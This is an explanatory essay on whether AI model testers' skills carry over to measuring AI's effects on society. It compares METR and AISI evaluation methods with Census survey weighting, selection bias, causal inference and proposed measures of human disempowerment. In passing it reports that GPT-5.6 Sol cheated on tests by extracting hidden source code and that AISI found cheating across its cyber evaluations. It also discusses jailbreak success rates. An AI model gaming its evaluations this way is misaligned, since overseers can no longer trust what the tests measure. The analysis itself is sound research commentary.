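# Whether model-evaluation expertise transfers to measuring society-wide effects of AI

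## What do model testers do, and what do people who measure society do?

Model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, often before its developer releases it. Social measurement estimates facts about a population, or causes and effects within it, such as how many firms use AI or whether AI has changed whom they hire. The two fields developed separately, and model testers mostly come from machine learning, software engineering and computer security, while people who measure society mostly come from statistics, economics and survey research. In the past two years or so, governments have begun to ask organisations built to test models how AI is affecting work, institutions and people's control over their own lives.

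Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

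### A model test

Model testers design tests around specific worries. One of METR's worries is that AI could take over AI research and improve faster than people can supervise, so it measures how long a technical task an agent can finish alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this measure the time horizon and bases it on how long tasks take human experts. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

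Model testers then build the test. METR has assembled over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a computer can check. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length.

The testers then have to do capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to bring out the best performance a model can give. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The improvement can be as large as that from five to twenty times as much training compute. AISI says it most wants to avoid underestimating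 what a model can do. A test has failed in its main purpose if testers report that a model cannot help with an attack and a patient criminal then finds a prompt with which it can. METR does its elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where it also picks the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. It keeps a larger, separate test set for the real measurement.

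The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in that test set, around a thousand runs in all. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to estimate the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human, and finds the task length at which that chance is one half. The runs should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least a week or two because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the agent cheated.

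How testers grade a model's runs can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research.

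In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not an isolated case. AISI has also shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the capability that testers measure.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, describes it as adversarial probing to find vulnerabilities. One successful attack counts as a finding, even without a curve or a confidence interval.

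### A social measurement

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey estimates, among many other things, what share of American businesses use AI. Its procedure, described in the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), starts with a population of US employer businesses that excludes farms, railways, public administration and some other categories.

Surveyors draw a sample from a list called the sampling frame. Here the frame is the bureau's Business Register, after staff have removed firms that have closed or fall outside the survey's scope. A firm missing from the register cannot be selected, however large the sample. Every year the bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from the frame, taking the same percentage from each stratum (in most cases one sector in one state). It splits them into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so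 each firm receives the voluntary survey every twelve weeks for a year.

Many firms do not answer, and much of the method exists to deal with them. Survey weighting gives each respondent a number that says how many members of the population it stands for. The bureau begins with the weight that follows from the sampling: a firm with a one-in-five chance of selection stands for five firms. It then sorts the sample into cells by state and number of employees, and scales up the firms that replied so that they also stand for the silent firms in their cell. Suppose a cell holds 100 sampled firms of equal weight and 25 reply; each of the 25 then counts four times over. The bureau repeats the exercise with cells defined by sector and number of employees, merging cells that have too few respondents. In symbols:

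final weight = sampling weight × state-and-size adjustment × sector-and-size adjustment

share using AI = total final weight of firms answering "yes" ÷ total final weight of all firms answering the question

All of this assumes that the firms in a cell that did not respond resemble those that did. If businesses enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to respond, the estimate will be too high, and reweighting by state, sector and size will not correct it. This is selection bias, error that arises because those who enter a study differ from those who do not. The bureau publishes standard errors, which it calculates by dropping a tenth of the sample at a time and seeing how far the estimate moves, but it warns that they measure only sampling variability, not systematic bias.

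Between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a longer set of AI questions in the same survey, reports a share of 18%. That share rises to 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employment, because large firms use AI much more. The weighted figure comes closer to describing where people work.

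Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives a third figure, 46.6%, based on the spending data of a company that sells corporate cards. Payments are in some ways better evidence than a manager's answer on a form. But Ramp sees only the spending of its own customers, who were not sampled to represent the country's firms. Ramp's criticism of the official question had merit, because for years the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau widened this in November 2025 to AI used in "any of its business functions". Ramp says the official rate stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years under the old wording. The later rise therefore reflects both the new wording and a change in the firms, and the two effects cannot be separated using the headline series alone. Statisticians would call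 this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture.

Because the survey is repeated, researchers can use it to check firms' forecasts against later results, which a single round would not allow. TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper that compared firms' forecasts of their own AI use with what they reported six months later. Firms that responded in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share of AI users to rise by more than 25%, but it rose by 14%. By the end of 2025, forecasts and outcomes nearly matched. A missed survey round leaves a permanent gap, whereas a model tester can usually rerun a failed test the next day. The bureau lost three rounds of data to the federal shutdown of autumn 2025 and will not try to collect them later.

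A survey of this sort describes. Finding out what AI has caused takes other tools:

- A *randomised trial* assigns people or firms by lot to receive something or go without it, so that any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the thing itself.
- *Administrative data* are records that an organisation keeps to run a service, such as tax or payroll files, and that researchers reuse. They can cover nearly everyone the service touches, but they hold only what the service needed to know.
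- A *longitudinal panel* is a group of people or firms that researchers measure repeatedly over time, which lets them see who changed and in what order. The Census survey is a panel for one year, after which the bureau replaces the entire sample.
- *Econometrics* is the body of statistical methods with which economists estimate relationships and causes, mostly from data that no one produced by experiment. An econometrician might compare firms that took up AI early with similar firms that took it up late.

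Side by side, the crafts look like this:

| | Model evaluation | Social measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can this model finish a day's software work, or carry out a cyberattack? | What share of firms use AI, and has it changed whom they hire? |
| Unit studied | A model attempting a task | A person, household, firm or region |
| Data | Scores and transcripts that the testers generate | Survey answers, administrative records, trial outcomes |
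| Timescale | Days to weeks, often against a release date | Months for an estimate, years for a trend |
| Tools | Task suites, scaffolds, elicitation, red-teaming, automatic grading | Sampling frames, weights, panels, randomised trials, econometrics |
| Usual training | Machine learning, software engineering, security | Statistics, economics, survey methods |
| Characteristic error | Underestimating a model through weak elicitation, or misgrading one that cheats | Taking those who answered for everyone, or a correlation for a cause |

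### Why governments ask testers about society

METR's procedure does not observe employers, workers in ordinary jobs or voters. AISI has also said that its cyber tests do not show how models would perform against defended company systems (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). Yet people keep asking testers about AI's effects on society, largely because the testers are already in place.

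The model testers at AISI have money, staff, early access to models and ministers' attention. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI their systems before public release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel this, and that it lost access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold new models back. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August 2025 (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, relied on a letter from AISI when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could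 outrun human control (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

AISI's remit has shifted since its launch, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said it would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. When it took its present name in February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would focus on security and not on bias or freedom of speech. Within months, though, AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* described a new team to monitor how different sectors deploy AI, and listed the labour market among its wider interests. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks.

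The same mixing appears in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for which AISI provides part of the secretariat. The report classes labour-market effects and threats to human autonomy as "systemic risks" and covers them in the same volume as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also finds that harms such as AI-assisted scams are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence remain limited. Measuring prevalence requires data about a population, which more model tests will not provide.

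Staff, access and attention explain why a minister would call AISI, but they are not evidence that AISI can answer the minister's question. At best, seeing models early gives its staff some warning of which effects to start measuring. Survey researchers need that warning because they can't collect a baseline after the effects have begun.

### What "transfer" and "credible" would mean

Model testers' expertise transfers if what they learned by testing models helps them produce estimates of society-wide effects about as accurate as those of people trained in social measurement, and report the error in them about as candidly. Engineers who send out a questionnaire show that they can do the new work, but not that they meet this standard. An institute that hires ten econometricians gains expertise, but its testers' skills may have contributed nothing to the result. The difference between transfer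 and hiring matters to governments because transfer would let them use the staff they already employ.

To do both kinds of work credibly, a single institution would need skill in each, the trust of outsiders, and the freedom to publish what it finds. Testing bodies have had trouble with the freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments. A joint assessment by CAISI and AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared in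 July.

Secrecy does less harm to a model test than to a social statistic, because a developer can fix a flaw without the public ever hearing about it. An estimate of how many people AI has put out of work is mainly useful to people outside the office that produced it, and they have little reason to trust a data series that officials can discontinue.

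## Are the two crafts estimating the same kind of quantity?

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. Model testers and social statisticians can share a worry and still have different estimands. Suppose both worry that an AI assistant tells patients to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A red-teamer wants to know whether anyone can get the assistant to do this. A health ministry may want to know how many patients receive such advice, or whether patients with access to the assistant stop their medicine more often than they would without it.

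The red-teamer is looking for a maximum:

best performance = max over s in S of p(s)

Here, s is one set-up (a prompt plus the tools and software that surround the model), S is the collection of set-ups the tester could try, and p(s) is the chance that the model gives the advice under s. In a capability test, p(s) is an average score over tasks, so METR's time horizon is an average that METR computes after searching for a good scaffold.

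The number of patients who receive the advice, as a share of all patients, is a prevalence. Statisticians estimate it with a weighted mean:

prevalence = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The value yᵢ is 1 if person i received the advice and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that person's survey weight. The Census Bureau's share of firms using AI has this form.

Whether the assistant changes what patients do is a causal effect:

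average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is what a patient would do with the assistant, Y(0) is what the same patient would do without it, and E is the average over the population. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for one patient, so researchers need a randomised trial or a good substitute for one.

A maximum and a mean can differ greatly even for one model and one set of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reused 160 prompts that an earlier team had written to test whether models refuse harmful requests. The earlier team had asked Llama 2 7B Chat each question once and counted 31% of the answers as harmful compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more varied, and counted a prompt as successful if any of the 50 answers complied. By that measure, 83% of the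 prompts succeeded, close to the 88% that the earlier team had reported for its best jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). The two teams used different automatic judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the increase comes from counting the best of 50 answers.

More data also affects the two estimates differently. Trying more set-ups can raise the best result a red-teamer has found but never lower it, so that result is a lower bound on the true maximum. A larger random sample narrows the uncertainty around a prevalence estimate without tending to push it up or down.

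### From a red-team result to harm

Getting from the assistant's behaviour to harm in society takes a chain of quantities:

yearly harm = users × uses per user × rate of the behaviour in ordinary use × share who act on it × harm to each person who acts

In an invented example, thirty million people each have 200 conversations a year with the assistant. One conversation in a million contains the bad advice, 5% of the people who receive it follow it, and each of them then needs £2,000 of hospital care. That makes 6,000 conversations with bad advice, 300 patients and £600,000 in hospital costs a year. If one conversation in ten thousand contained the bad advice, there would be 30,000 patients and £60 million in costs.

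Suppose a red team finds a prompt that draws out the advice in 80% of attempts. This result bears only on the third link, the rate of the behaviour, and it leaves that rate very uncertain because patients may never type anything like the red team's prompt. The rate could still be one in a million or one in ten thousand, and the second would imply a hundred times as much harm.

Multiplying the averages assumes that the links are unrelated. If the most anxious patients both talk to the assistant most and follow its advice most readily, the total is too low. Some of the 300 patients would also have stopped their medicine without the assistant, so finding the harm it caused requires estimating Y(0) and subtracting it.

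For a determined attacker, though, the maximum is often the right thing to measure. The attacker will search for a working prompt much as the red team did, and one success may be enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define an aggregate risk for such cases, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

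If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a problem, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a million queries after release have a 63% chance of triggering it. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast some of this risk from small tests by measuring how much riskier the riskiest queries get as the number of queries grows. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries after release, and in the misuse experiments a model wrote both sets. The method accounts for the scale of use but doesn't test whether the queries resemble what people type.

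Software and setting alter the rate too. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it and the context, including who uses it. In the paper's hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model, but one clinic's model answers a question about a drug interaction at once, while the other's software makes it ask about current medicines and allergies first. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both clinics. In an experiment with three models, a prompt designed to help users check answers raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. A tester therefore can't measure the software's effect once and apply it to every model.

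Before a system is released, testers have no ordinary use of it to study. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that testers cannot simply replay conversations from an older system, because what users type depends on what the system has told them. Testers can simulate users, but they must then show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

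### How a million people's logs can be worth fourteen answers

After release, an AI company can look for the behaviour in its own usage logs. With millions of users, sampling error is tiny, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that the survey statistician's worries no longer matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this is wrong with an identity for the error of any sample average:

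error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The term f is the share of the population in the data, and the standard deviation σ measures how much people differ in the outcome. The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is between being in the data and having the outcome. If people with the outcome are more likely to appear in the data, ρ is positive and the average comes out too high. The identity is algebraic and holds for every dataset whose recorded values are correct.

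Suppose a country has 30 million workers, half of whom use AI to draft most of what they write. A company holds logs for 1 million of the workers and wants to estimate that half. Then f = 1/30, (1 − f) ÷ f = 29, and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome that is true of half the population. Let ρ be 0.05:

error = 0.05 × √29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

The company would report about 63% instead of 50%. With a million people, the conventional margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

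A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. Here it means that a worker who drafts with AI has a 4.2% chance of being in the logs and any other worker has a 2.4% chance, which is hardly a surprising difference for an AI company's customers. Meng also gives a formula for the size of the simple random sample that would do equally well:

equivalent random sample ≈ f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ² = (1 ÷ 29) × 400 ≈ 14

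So the company learns about as much from the logs of a million workers as it would from 14 workers drawn at random. If it had logs for half the country and ρ stayed the same, that number would rise only to 400. Random sampling works so well because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.0002 in a population of this size. Estimating ρ requires an outside benchmark, because the logs include only people who were recorded.

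*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys of Covid vaccination with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses. Carnegie Mellon University researchers' survey of Facebook users received about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. Axios–Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Its error was about 4 points. The paper calculates that a week of the Facebook survey in April was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

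The Facebook survey's weights did not correct for education, and the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in the weighted sample than in the population. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still badly off.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who worked on the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. They argued that the survey performed well for its intended goals, and that Meng's measure suits only estimating a level for a whole population and leaves out errors in the answers themselves. Their criticism of the measure is right, and it matters for AI because a log can misrecord what a user did as well as leave users out. Their defence of the survey is weaker. Its designers meant it mainly for comparisons over time and between places, but its error grew from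 a few points in January to 17 in May, so it got the trend wrong too. Its ranking of the states in March also agreed poorly with the CDC's, though agreement improved by May.

The pattern also appears outside America. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a large online survey in India overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, and a much smaller designed survey by 14%. Small surveys and professionally run ones can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 survey estimates of vaccination among Germans aged 18 to 59 with official figures, and found errors from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median error of 9.8 points. One of the two big American failures also came from the Census Bureau, which employs some of the most experienced survey statisticians anywhere. Training in social measurement teaches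 people where to look for selection bias, but it doesn't guarantee that they will remove it.

### One applicant's gain can be another's loss

A causal effect raises a difficulty that better sampling cannot solve. In the formula E[Y(1) − Y(0)], each person's outcome depends only on whether that person receives the treatment. This doesn't hold under interference, when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

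In a hypothetical job market, 1,000 applicants compete for 100 jobs, and each has a 10% chance of being hired. Twenty of them use an AI system to improve their applications, which raises their chance to 15%, so three of them are hired instead of two. Because the number of jobs is fixed, the other 980 applicants compete for the remaining 97, and their chance falls to 9.9%. Ignoring chance variation, a trial comparing the two groups would find a benefit of about five percentage points.

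Now give everyone the AI system. Employers still hire 100 people out of 1,000, and the rate is 10%, exactly where it began:

effect on one applicant, when few others have help = 15% − 10% = 5 points

effect of giving everyone help = 10% − 10% = 0

Enlarging the trial would not reveal this. If half the applicants have help, and help still makes a person one and a half times as likely to be hired, then 12% of the helped applicants and 8% of the others get jobs. The trial shows a four-point difference, although the total number of hires has not changed. Two of those points are the helped applicants' gain, and the other two are the loss to everyone else. The trial correctly measures the advantage of having help in that market, but multiplying that advantage by the size of the workforce gives a large rise in employment that did not happen.

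In reality the number of jobs might change. Better applications could help employers find suitable people faster, or firms that use AI could grow and hire more. To find out, economists have to compare whole labour markets in which different shares of people have the technology. Model testers rarely need to make this kind of comparison, because their runs don't affect one another. When METR's agent makes six attempts at a task, success on one doesn't change the chances of success on the other five.

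### What would count as human influence?

Vaccination and employment have fairly clear definitions. Governments and AI researchers also want to know whether people are losing influence over society, but influence is harder to define, which is a problem even before anyone collects data.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI replaces that work, one reason these systems serve people disappears, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. For example, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. People could stay rich and keep voting while their choices had less and less effect.

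Wallach and colleagues recommend a four-level framework, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, for turning such an idea into a number. The *background concept* is the broad collection of meanings that people attach to a term. A *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. *Measurement instruments* are the procedures for observing them, such as questionnaires, annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and the *measurements* are the resulting numbers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They narrow the background concept to certain groups and linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, then have trained annotators count the patterns in a model's outputs, and add up the counts.

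Separating the levels lets people argue about a definition before it is built into software. A person with a disability who knows nothing about classifiers can still notice that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", as happened in the team's own work.

Applied to business use of AI and to human influence, the framework gives very different results:

| Level | Business use of AI | Human influence over the economy |
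|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Firms taking up AI | People's ability to steer what the economy does and for whom |
| Systematised concept | Use of AI in any of a firm's business functions | Several rival definitions |
| Instruments | The Census Bureau's questionnaire, sampling frame and weights | Proposed indicators, such as labour's share of GDP |
| Measurements | 17% to 20% of US firms, December 2025 to early May 2026 | No accepted data series |

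Kulveit and colleagues propose many indicators: labour's and AI's separate shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. They concede that for many of the systems being measured, researchers have no external reference point to check a measure against.

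Labour's share of GDP is one of the few indicators on the list with a long history, and in the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century. But it may not track human influence. It could fall while people kept control through share ownership and public spending, or hold steady while well-paid managers approved whatever an AI system recommended. Statisticians would normally check a doubtful indicator against a trusted one, as Bradley and colleagues checked the surveys against the CDC's count, but nobody has a trusted measure of human influence.

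Researchers have offered several definitions, and they disagree about what is being lost. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls a group a decisive coalition if its members can together determine the outcome of a decision. It proposes tracking the number, size and composition of the smallest such groups. For example, on a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems hold two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human, but every group still includes at least one person. If AI systems hold three seats, they can decide without any human vote.

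This is precise and would let researchers compare a company with a parliament, but counting seats misses an AI system's influence over a board of five people who always follow its advice. Moon and Boudreaux allow for AI systems that control which options reach the decision-makers, but someone would have to identify those cases in thousands of organisations every year. They report that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and recommend that governments begin to monitor it.

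*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) starts from a single person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = value the person could have secured alone − expected value the person secures with the AI

Both terms use the person's original goals, so the AI system cannot improve the score by changing what the person wants. The score is a causal effect, and interference affects it as it affected the job applicants. Each worker might secure more with an AI assistant than without one, even as workers as a group lose the bargaining power that came from employers needing them. The individual scores would still add up to a gain.

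Other researchers fit the definition to the data they can get. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. Two of the four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the team chose a narrower concept here because privacy rules limited them to single conversations. In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, they found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. They say that the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe is more structural and more permanent. A rise in the rate they measured would be worrying, but a steady rate would be poor evidence that citizens still had influence over the state.

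For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with components such as the share of social time people spend with other people and the share of decisions about what audiences see that receive meaningful human oversight. One component divides the diversity of AI-generated culture by that of a human baseline and caps the result at 1. A country whose films and songs all came from AI systems could get the maximum score on that component if they were at least as varied as the human baseline. The other components might lower the total, but the size of the effect would depend on their weights. Choosing those weights means deciding how much variety should count relative to human authorship.

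That is a value judgment that more data won't settle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that any score depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is spread among people. If a few executives directed everything in a country through AI, the country could score high for humans as a group even though nearly everyone living there would score close to zero.

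Even a simple count of AI use would need interpretation. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that programmers who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. It suggests sending human overseers cases they ought to reject, to find those who rubber-stamp AI decisions. This is a red-teamer's method, and it would give good evidence about the overseers tested. To learn how common rubber-stamping is across a country's banks or hospitals, researchers would need to sample overseers and would again be estimating a weighted mean.

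### Is model testing already a social science?

Wallach and colleagues also make the stronger claim that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. Testers try to measure things like reasoning, safety and stereotyping, which no one can observe directly and which people disagree about. Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to measure democracy or ideology. If the claim is right, the two crafts share a theory of measurement, and a good tester has already met some of the problems of measuring society.

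For a large part of model testing the claim holds up well. Chouldechova and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Wallach paper, treat a jailbreak success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. The population is a distribution of harmful requests, the tester's list of prompts is a sample from it, and the automatic judge that labels each answer is an imperfect instrument. They derive the bias that a bad judge introduces:

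expected measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Here α is the real success rate. In the paper's example, attacks succeed against two models exactly half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, and one model wrongly looks safer than the other. A survey statistician would use the same formula for a question that some respondents misunderstand.

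They also found failures that any questionnaire designer would recognise. The 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts said to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A high success rate on such prompts shows that a model answers ordinary questions.

The shared theory can express part of the difference between red-teaming and measuring prevalence as a choice of population, and either population needs a sampling design. Wallach and colleagues note that a researcher who wants to know what typical users will encounter should sample outputs from typical use, while one building safeguards might sample from adversarial use.

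Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming serves as an "existence proof", showing that a model can fail in some way without estimating how often. Meng's identity, the statistician's main tool for judging biased data, applies to averages, and he describes extending it to a population's maximum or minimum as an open problem. A tester looking for the worst thing a model can do therefore can't use it.

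The theory also gives the least help with the hardest parts of social measurement. Wallach and colleagues put the choice of population and the sampling design in an appendix, outside their four levels, because social scientists who use the framework often start with a dataset they already have. Someone could learn all four levels and still not know what to do when firms ignore a questionnaire (METR had this problem when few people answered one of its surveys), or how to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession. The levels help people decide what to measure and whether an instrument measures it, but they don't supply a sampling frame or a comparison group.

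The claim also does not describe how testers work now. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from a vague concept straight to a benchmark, so no one can say exactly what the score measures. They also say that using their framework does not require talking to social scientists, though doing so is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. Testers could therefore learn the common theory fairly quickly, but the fact that it applies to both crafts is a poor reason to assume they have already learned it from years of running benchmarks.

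## Which skills already move between the two crafts?

Model testers have begun to publish data on how people use AI, and some model tests now use statistics that social scientists rely on. AISI says its societal resilience team borrows methods from both the social sciences and technical AI research. In the projects so far, the engineering and automatic text sorting have carried over from model testing almost unchanged. Researchers still need a sampling design to work out whom the results describe, and a causal design to work out what AI caused.

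### Collecting public data

An AI agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. Many developers publish these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Each MCP server is a small program that provides one or more tools. The tools that people publish and download therefore give some idea of what agents are doing.

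Stein (2026), in the AISI study *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and found 73,338 possible servers offering tools to AI agents. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, help it reason, or let it act on something outside itself. Among the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to download records, action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

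A team that builds model tests can do all of this early and without retraining. Stein's data include an unofficial Google Calendar tool from December 2024, several months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their products. The data also show that the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which interests the Bank of England, AISI's partner in the monitoring. Few business surveys would have included a question about payments by AI agents in January 2025.

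Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. Installing the same server on a new virtual machine adds to the count each time, while switching on a ready-made connector inside a chatbot adds nothing. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, so downloads do seem to lean towards programmers. The method may also become outdated quickly, because an agent with a browser tool can book a flight or file a tax return, and the tool's description doesn't specify which. Stein suggests using tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions and following it with surveys, interviews and usage data.

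### Language models as graders

Social scientists call sorting tools into categories "coding", and they have long paid research assistants to do it. Model testers already have practice at it because they use language models to grade other models' answers.

Stein checked the language model's labels against those of 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, who labelled 100 tools each. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Agreement was 78% on the kind of work a tool supports, but about two thirds of the tools fell under software and IT, so a model that put every tool in that category might have scored nearly as well. The human labellers also agreed only weakly with one another on this question (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the categories themselves were probably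 part of the problem.

Automatic graders also make systematic mistakes. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* reports that they tend to favour answers from models of their own family, and can favour longer answers or certain keywords. AISI addresses this with a regression that includes the grader as a variable, so researchers can compare the models under test and estimate how much a language model's grades differ from a person's in the same analysis.

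Another remedy is to have people recheck some of the grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that uses human labels to correct a judge's results, and that reports nothing if there are fewer than 15 such labels. In an invented example, a judge reads 10,000 conversations and marks 12% of them as being about losing a job. People then reread 300 of these, chosen at random. The judge had marked 11% of the 300, but the people mark only 8%:

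corrected share = 12% + (8% − 11%) = 9%

This repairs the grading, provided that the 300 really are a random draw, but it does nothing about selection bias in the log.

### Reading a million conversations without opening them

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted to know what people use it for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that it built:

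1. For each conversation in a sample, Clio records attributes called facets. It computes some directly, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, such as a short statement of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
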